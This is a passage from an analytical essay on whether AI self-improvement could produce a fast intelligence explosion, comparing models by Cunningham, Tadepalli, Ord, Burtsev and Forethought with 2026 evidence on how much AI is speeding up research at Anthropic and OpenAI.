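The standard model takes for granted that a 1% gain in efficiency brings 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption. They break the loop into steps and give each an elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. To find the strength of the whole loop, one multiplies the elasticities. Progress accelerates without more chips or people if

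return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency > 1

In the standard model, the second and third terms multiply to 1, so the condition is still that the return be above 1. But if a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.5% to research effort, the return has to be above 2. None of the central estimates for software in the table is that high. The threshold is therefore much higher for AI that helps with only part of the research than for AI that does all of it. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate from current data that the product of all three terms is below 1 but rising.

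Even full automation of research doesn't guarantee acceleration. In this framework, an intelligence explosion follows only if the product is large enough, and ideas would still get harder to find even if a machine could do all the research. Good, by contrast, thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

The elasticities can also change as AI improves, so an acceleration may be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. AI may improve that process quickly, but even if its cost falls to nothing, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI starts to improve the other process as well. A spurt can also end because there is little room left for improvement. For example, code that already uses a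 chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast.

AI could get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else, because the self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that AI research uses. Programming and mathematics have answers that a computer can check, which makes them easier to train for than, say, running a company. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration in such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might leave the rest of the economy growing about as fast as before, at least for a while. The date of such an acceleration wouldn't be the date of the singularity, unless the narrow system went on to discover how to build a broader one. Cunningham and colleagues think that's possible, for instance if the system found algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

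However, the software loop doesn't have to cross the threshold alone. Cunningham and colleagues also include economic loops, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips and data, and they add the strengths of these loops to that of the software loop. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the economic loops 0.4, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate. But if that acceleration depended on making more chips, the singularity could come earlier and still not arrive within months of human-level AI.

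### Cheaper AI and more able AI

In the standard model, a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher are equivalent to some smaller number of brilliant ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. In this model, AI's capability rises when it can do a larger share of the tasks, and its efficiency rises when it gets more done with the same computing power on the tasks it can already do. Improving at a task it can already do counts as efficiency, even though most people would call that becoming more capable.

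A software-driven acceleration requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but people still have to do the rest, which limits progress. If only capability improves, AI takes over more of the tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so there is less AI labor for each. Neither can make up for a shortfall in the other, and in the long run the slower one limits the rate of progress.

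The human share of the work may hold research back less than it appears to, because people can concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and its labor is practically unlimited. If research needs every task in fixed proportion, people spend all their time on the remaining tenth, and research can go up to ten times as far. Tadepalli's central assumption, taken from *GATE*, is that a laboratory can partly make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another, which raises the limit to about 370 times. But nobody has measured how well research tasks can substitute for one another, so the limit could be between these figures or outside them.

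No complete list of the tasks in AI research exists, so Tadepalli estimates the growth of AI capability from time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Slightly under half of the growth in time horizons came from better software and the rest from more computation. If the supply of chips is fixed, only the software part counts toward an acceleration.

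This gives a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both above the threshold of 1. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Capability exceeded the threshold in 85% of the runs, efficiency in 56%, and both together in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two, which held in 80% of the runs. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs would.

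The figure for capability is less reliable than 85% suggests. It depends on how research work divides between short and long tasks, and only 15 of the tasks in the main sample took people more than four hours. Moving the cutoff from four hours to one lowers the share of remaining work that each doubling automates from 60% to about 30%. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with a clear scope and automatic scoring. If untidy work is harder to automate, the human share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

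Whether the return to efficiency is 1.07 or slightly below 1 makes little difference to the date of the singularity, because progress doesn't change abruptly at 1. On the assumptions of the earlier example, ten doublings take about 12 years with a return of 0.9 and about 8.5 years with a return of 1.1. A return near 1 allows a fast takeoff only if AI labor greatly speeds up research at the start.

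Tadepalli's model doesn't cover the stage when AI can do all the research very well, because it assumes some tasks always remain for people. If AI had better judgment than any human researcher about which ideas to pursue, the model would count that only as greater efficiency. Ord's lower bound applies to this later stage, when AI might also become more intelligent. Before then, the tasks that AI can't do may keep progress below what the standard model predicts.

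## What could hold self-improvement back?

The standard model has only one input, AI labor, and every improvement takes effect immediately. A real laboratory also needs time to train its models, computing power for experiments, people for the tasks AI can't do, data, electricity and chips. A shortage of any of these might stop a takeoff, cap its speed or merely delay it. A takeoff that begins around 2030 could lose several years to delays and still end well before 2045.

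### How short can one trip around the loop get?

One of the oldest arguments for a vertical asymptote starts from the price of computers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, observed that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every four years. He assumed that this pace depends on the number of computer scientists, so that adding an equal number of artificial ones would cut the doubling time to two years. In symbols,

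dx/dt = 0.173 c x and dc/dt = S x

where x is computing power per dollar, c is the size of the research community (with the human community counting as 1) and S is yearly spending on AI researchers. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, c becomes infinite after 11 years. With ten times as much money it takes 4.6 years, and with a tenth as much, 21.5. Solomonoff didn't expect a real infinity, which he took as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He did think it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

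Ord reduces the idea to a simple series. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years they have completed infinitely many doublings.

Solomonoff's equations treat feedback as instantaneous, as does the standard model. Ord instead counts separate trips around the loop. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth trip and ΔAₙ the capability that it adds. He proves that capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if

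Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite

An asymptote requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the gains to add up to more than any finite amount. Both conditions must hold. If successive generations take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however large the gains. If the times shrink only slightly faster, tiny and diminishing gains are enough, provided they still add up without limit.

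Generation times are unlikely to shrink to nothing. Suppose they can't go below three months, roughly the time it takes to train a leading model. The first four doublings in the series stay on schedule, but the fifth takes three months instead of six weeks, and so does every doubling after it.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
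| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3¾ years | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times |

Growth no longer has an asymptote and settles into a steady exponential of 16-fold a year. But the takeoff is only a little later, with a thousandfold speed-up taking five and a quarter years instead of just under four.

Growth can also be much faster than this without an asymptote, if each trip brings a larger proportional gain than the last. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every three months passes four billion in 15 months, but it is still finite on every date. Ord thinks growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote is much more likely than the standard model suggests. On one path he finds plausible, growth speeds up as machines replace people in the loop, settles into a fast exponential when the generation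 time stops falling, and finally levels off at some ceiling. That ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself, for example if neural networks or silicon chips can't go any further. The ceiling would prevent superintelligence only if it were close to human level.

Nobody knows whether three months is the right minimum. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but they find no direct evidence on how far either approach can go. Ord notes that some loops, such as an agent rewriting its own tools, take only seconds, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

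The fastest forecasts depend on how quickly improvements reach the AIs doing the research. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing else runs short. In their calculation, software quality first doubles in four and a half months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the ninth takes about two weeks. Progress could keep to that schedule only if most improvements reached those AIs without a new three-month training run, or if training became far shorter.

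### What a delay does to the gap

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into a model of AI research. His central quantity is a reproduction number, R, which plays the same part as k in Yudkowsky's chain reaction:

R = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next AI) / rate at which research gets harder

If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round. More chips or researchers speed this up, but the delay before improvements feed back sets a limit. If that delay is τ, the advantage from a small improvement can grow at a rate of at most ln R / τ. With R at 2 and a delay of six months, it can at most double every six months, however much a company spends. To go faster, the company has to shorten the delay or raise R.

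Burtsev then simulates several strengths of feedback, all with a six-month delay. He puts human-level AI halfway to the limit of what present methods can achieve, and superintelligence 80% of the way there.

| Strength of feedback | Human-level AI, years from 2026 | Superintelligence, years from 2026 | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
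| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev set the first row so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050, in line with expert surveys, and chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behavior, so the dates aren't forecasts. The strongest feedback brings human-level AI forward by about 20 years and superintelligence by about 91, because its effects compound over time. People who roughly agree on when human-level AI will arrive can therefore disagree widely about how long superintelligence will take to follow.

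In the last row, the gap is shorter than a single delay, so human-level AI contributes nothing to the research that leads to superintelligence. Its less capable predecessors have already sped up research enough. A slow loop therefore guarantees a long gap only if it starts with human-level AI, but AI is already contributing to AI research.

### Do more researchers need more computing power?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whether this holds back a takeoff depends on whether researchers and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, so a million clever researchers could get by with a few well-chosen experiments. If they are complements, each is of little use without the other, so adding researchers without more computing power would help little, like hiring ten more bakers for a bakery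 with one oven.

Economists measure how easily computing power can replace researchers with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions.

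Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard formula to turn this into a maximum speed. If K is computing power and L is research labor, both equal to 1 today and equally important, then

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows. With K fixed at 1, the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), even with unlimited superintelligent labor.

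| Elasticity of substitution, σ | ρ | Maximum speed-up with today's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | No maximum |

Complements therefore cap the speed of a takeoff driven by software alone, and small differences in σ change the cap greatly. Estimates of σ from the rest of the economy imply a maximum speed-up of between about 2 and 100 times, with American manufacturing at about 6. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up would be impossible if the cap were 6, but easily possible if it were 32. Even after reaching the cap, progress would slow, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could no longer grow.

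Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they could see how strongly the companies shifted towards it. Their first model gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes.

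Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's best AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation got cheaper. This time the estimate is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

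If σ is above 1, whether progress accelerates depends on the return to research, as in the standard model. If σ is below 1, lasting acceleration on fixed hardware would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

The data are too weak to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This is especially a problem for the second model, which then treats the number of large experiments as constant and uses training computation to explain a figure calculated from training computation. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research.

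There is still a good argument for the second model. Better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs, but they also make the best models more advanced. If experiments must grow in scale with the best models to stay informative, a more efficient algorithm doesn't increase the number of useful experiments a company can run. Chan and colleagues accept that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, though researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones.

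Forethought replies that, over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If those experiments were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is strong evidence against fixed proportions, though it doesn't rule out a milder version in which large experiments help a lot and companies partly make up for having fewer of them.

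Forethought also distrusts estimates of σ from other industries. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, while a takeoff would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. And over longer periods σ tends to come out closer to 1, perhaps because companies invent methods that suit whichever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in this way within weeks.

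Based on these arguments, Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of computing power makes little difference until research labor has grown about 100,000-fold. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training computation within a year. The estimate rests partly on a judgment that a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible, which a skeptic may not share.

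Even when σ is exactly 1 and there is no cap, limited computing power can make progress fade, because extra labor counts only in proportion to its share of research spending. According to a summary of *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, computing power accounts for about two thirds of that spending, which cuts the effective return to research to about a third of its value and puts it below 1. On those figures, a software takeoff could still begin with a jump in speed, but it would slow down unless the supply of chips also grew.

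### The tasks AI can't do yet

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. AI takes over 90% of the work and does it 100 times as fast, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The AI's share takes 0.9 days and the human share takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is only about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Extending the AI to 99% of the work at the original speed helps much more, making the project about 50 times faster.

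The remaining human tasks therefore cap the speed of research, but the cap rises as AI learns to do them. In Tadepalli's model, the most that L human researchers can achieve with unlimited AI labor is

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. Here σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another. If it is zero, halving the human share doubles the cap. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, halving the human share raises the cap about sixfold. A takeoff can therefore get past this obstacle if the human share keeps shrinking quickly, and stalls for as long as some substantial part of the work resists automation.

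Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on which tasks will take longest to automate. Debugging may be one, since GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. Choosing which ideas are worth pursuing may be another.

These tasks probably delay human-level AI more than they lengthen the gap after it, because human-level AI, by definition, has few of them left. If the last of them take until 2035, human-level AI will arrive late, but it will probably be far better than people at everything it learned earlier, so the gap could be very short. That delay would be a much bigger problem for a forecast of human-level AI in 2029 than for a forecast of a singularity before 2045.

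### Data, electricity and chips

The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. Companies have responded, as Aschenbrenner expected, by letting models practice on problems and learn from their mistakes. This method suits AI research better than biology, because a computer can check the results of AI research, while experiments on living cells are slow and give noisy results.

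In a separate article on data, Forethought replies that better software means getting the same capability from less data as well as less computing power, so a software takeoff would reduce its need for data as it proceeded. This is persuasive if better algorithms drive the progress, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most apparent progress in algorithms has really been progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. Filtering seems to give a one-time gain, while designing new practice problems may be easier to automate and continue. A data shortage looks unlikely to stop self-improvement in programming and mathematics, but it could delay progress for years in fields that need evidence from the physical world.

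A shortage of electricity or chips can delay human-level AI, because much of today's progress comes from larger computers. It can't prevent a takeoff driven purely by software from starting, because such a takeoff doesn't need more of either, but it can limit what happens once the software gains run low.

Burtsev illustrates this by assuming that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI. If the world has eight times the computing power that human-level AI needs when it arrives, hardware causes no delay. If it has only twice as much, hardware lengthens the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, and if it has three quarters of what is needed, both arrive later. He assumes that effective computing power grows by only about 28% a year, so a hundredfold increase takes 18 years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips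 has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take less than four years.

It is less certain that growth can continue at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That total is small compared with annual AI investment, which is approaching $1 trillion. A more basic limit is that spending can't outgrow the economy forever, so the supply of chips will eventually have to grow more slowly unless AI makes the economy grow faster. These are reasons to expect delay in a takeoff that depends on new hardware, possibly enough to affect whether it arrives before 2045.

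### Getting better at AI research alone

Progress could accelerate in the narrow abilities used in AI research without accelerating in the broad abilities that affect the economy. According to Cunningham and colleagues, whether the acceleration spreads depends on how much each further gain in algorithmic efficiency improves the broad abilities. If those improvements keep shrinking, for example because there is too little data on practical work, an acceleration inside the laboratory may have little effect outside it.

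Ord points out that an AI's time horizon could go to infinity with nothing dramatic happening, because this would mean only that the AI completes the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. It might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity. A vertical asymptote in the time-horizon curve would therefore show mastery of one set of tasks, and wouldn't be evidence of a singularity.

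Even within AI research, progress is likely to be uneven. An AI can quickly check whether a change makes a program run faster, but it may take a large training run to find out whether a new model design is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with the first sort of work than with the second, which makes growth spurts likely. When two processes share the cost of training, overall efficiency A follows from the efficiency of each:

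1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ start out equal and AI improves only A₂, the first doubling of A₂ raises overall efficiency by 33%, the second by 20%, the third by 11% and the fourth by 6%. For the same reason, AlphaEvolve's speed-up of one calculation barely shortened Gemini's training.

In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number falls below 1 as researchers exhaust their current methods, but a new kind of model or training can raise it again. Self-improvement might then come in spurts with slower periods between them. That would make the gap longer than a smooth curve fitted to the first spurt suggests. The length of the slower periods would depend on whether AI can find the new methods itself.

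Chan and colleagues note that even broad superintelligence may not greatly speed up technological progress, because scientists would still have to run physical experiments, manufacturers would need new supply chains for specialized materials, and both would have to comply with regulations. These delays would come after the takeoff, so they would not change the date of superintelligence, but they could postpone the singularity, which requires technology itself to change too fast to foresee.

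## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

By the best outside estimate, Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been up to a year earlier, and AI probably caused most of the increase. That is well short of the tenfold speed-up Aschenbrenner expects once AI does all the research. The companies' own figures sound more dramatic, but most measure how much work AI does rather than how fast research goes.

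### What the companies report

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. An October securities filing put the share above 90% for September. In *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter, though the two documents may count code differently.

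Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic also grades its research and development by Claude's role in it, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The company estimates that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

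Anthropic based these grades on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any further gain has to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

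In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. It reports that by mid-August its research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

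These are measures of input, and an agent can run for eight hours without achieving anything. OpenAI also has some evidence on results. According to an AI classifier, agents succeeded more often in July than in January across several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but this is hard to attribute to agents because OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot. High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

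### Why code isn't research speed

If researchers spend half their time coding and every result needs a fixed amount of code, making coding instantaneous can at most double both their results and the amount of code they write. A reader made this argument on LessWrong in response to METR researcher Thomas Kwa's analysis of the eightfold figure. If each result still needed the same amount of code, staff could write eight times as much only if coding had taken at least seven eighths of their time. It is more likely that they now write several times as much code for each result.

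Some of that extra code is useful but not very important. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, in which case the company didn't save four years of labor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, similarly guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

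In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) gave good reasons to distrust such polls when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge their own speed-ups.

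Even if the fourfold figure is accurate, progress wouldn't be four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses strong skepticism of this estimate and guesses that people working five times as fast would be enough. Later evidence favors Redwood's guess, since progress had roughly doubled by October, when staff were claiming only a 12-fold gain that was probably exaggerated.

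Redwood's guess is also a useful check on forecasts of a fast takeoff. If a fivefold gain in labor doubles the pace of progress, and the same relationship continues to hold, a tenfold speed-up needs about a 210-fold gain in labor. That is far beyond anything staff have claimed, but much smaller than the million-fold increase in research effort that Aschenbrenner assumes.

### From a slowdown to a doubling

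The most rigorous study of AI and programming found that AI made programmers slower. METR ran it in early 2025 with 16 developers who had spent years working on large open-source projects. Each listed real tasks from their own project, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, as IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

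This is weak evidence about AI's usefulness in late 2026. The sample was small, the developers knew their projects extremely well, and most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. But developers may well still overestimate how much AI helps them. If believing in a 20% speed-up means thinking a task took 80% as long, the developers in the study overestimated AI's help by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to about 2.7-fold. METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which may also be overestimates.

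METR then tried to measure the speed of progress itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

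The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include unreleased models, and an earlier estimate that left out the newest of these was 1.7.

The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

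METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times the old rate, and AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. But a good new idea can have the same effect on measured progress as automation. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index started rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to models that reason at length before answering. That acceleration was almost as large, and AI could do very little research at the time.

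METR had evidence beyond the index, but Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative before publication. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

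Giving outsiders access has already led to one correction of the public record. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version added that a speed-up of more than double was plausible, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's public statements therefore seem to have understated the acceleration, whereas a company hyping its product before a stock offering would be expected to overstate it.

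Interviews with staff suggest that AI is still mainly an assistant. The October figure of a 12-fold gain came from informal Slack polls, and METR considers it very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will matter more soon. It found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, having changed its mind several times during the assessment.

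### Can AI do the research itself?

AI systems are improving rapidly on benchmarks of research skills. In CORE-Bench, an AI gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues report that when the goal is to optimize something measurable, the best models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on the problem. The same models did badly on complex debugging.

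A high benchmark score doesn't always mean useful work. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, models went from almost complete failure to near-perfect scores in two years. But a March 2026 study that Chan and colleagues cite found that many fixes that pass the benchmark's tests would not be good enough for the projects to accept.

Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whose idea was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

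The test favors the AI, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is still informative, because both models faced the same kind of moment. But the results don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

A few AI systems have gone through the whole research process. Chan and colleagues report that one generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops have lower standards than the main conferences, so this shows competence more than excellence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

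AI has also done useful work on real systems. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two or three days. AlphaEvolve's improvements cut Gemini's training time, but by only 1%. These cases show that AI can speed up its own development, but not that the effect is large.

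The best evidence that AI can have important ideas comes from mathematics. The 2026 proofs concerning the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis settled questions that human mathematicians had failed to answer for generations, so the view that AI can handle only routine research is no longer plausible. Mathematics is a favorable case, though, because checking a proof by computer takes far fewer resources than testing a new model design. I. J. Good's argument requires machines that are good at designing machines, and the proofs are only indirect evidence of that.

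### Is the acceleration self-sustaining yet?

A doubling of the pace could be a one-time gain. An early singularity depends more on whether AI progress would keep speeding up without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation in September 2026, before METR's assessment came out, and concluded that it would not yet. In their calculation, progress keeps speeding up only if the return to research, multiplied by the two elasticities that link efficiency to capability and capability to research effort, exceeds 1.

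They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. For the link from efficiency to capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, multiplying training computation by e (about 2.7) goes with a gain of 6.5 points, which means that each doubling adds about 4.5. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent amount of extra computation would. The threshold for the remaining link is then

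required gain in research effort per point = 1 / (return to research × 6.5) = 1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%

Scoring one point higher takes about 15% more efficiency. With a return of 1, research effort then has to rise by the same 15% to keep efficiency growing at its old rate, because ideas have become harder to find. Progress accelerates if an AI that scores one point higher adds more than 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research more than 15% more productive.

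To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point was worth

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This is below the threshold for the acceleration to sustain itself, even though it uses a productivity figure that they consider very likely too high.

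The threshold is fragile, however, because it depends on the return to research, for which published estimates differ widely.

| Return to research | Basis | Required gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slowest estimate of efficiency growth | 31% |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models | 8% |
| 2.7 | Fastest estimate of efficiency growth | 6% |

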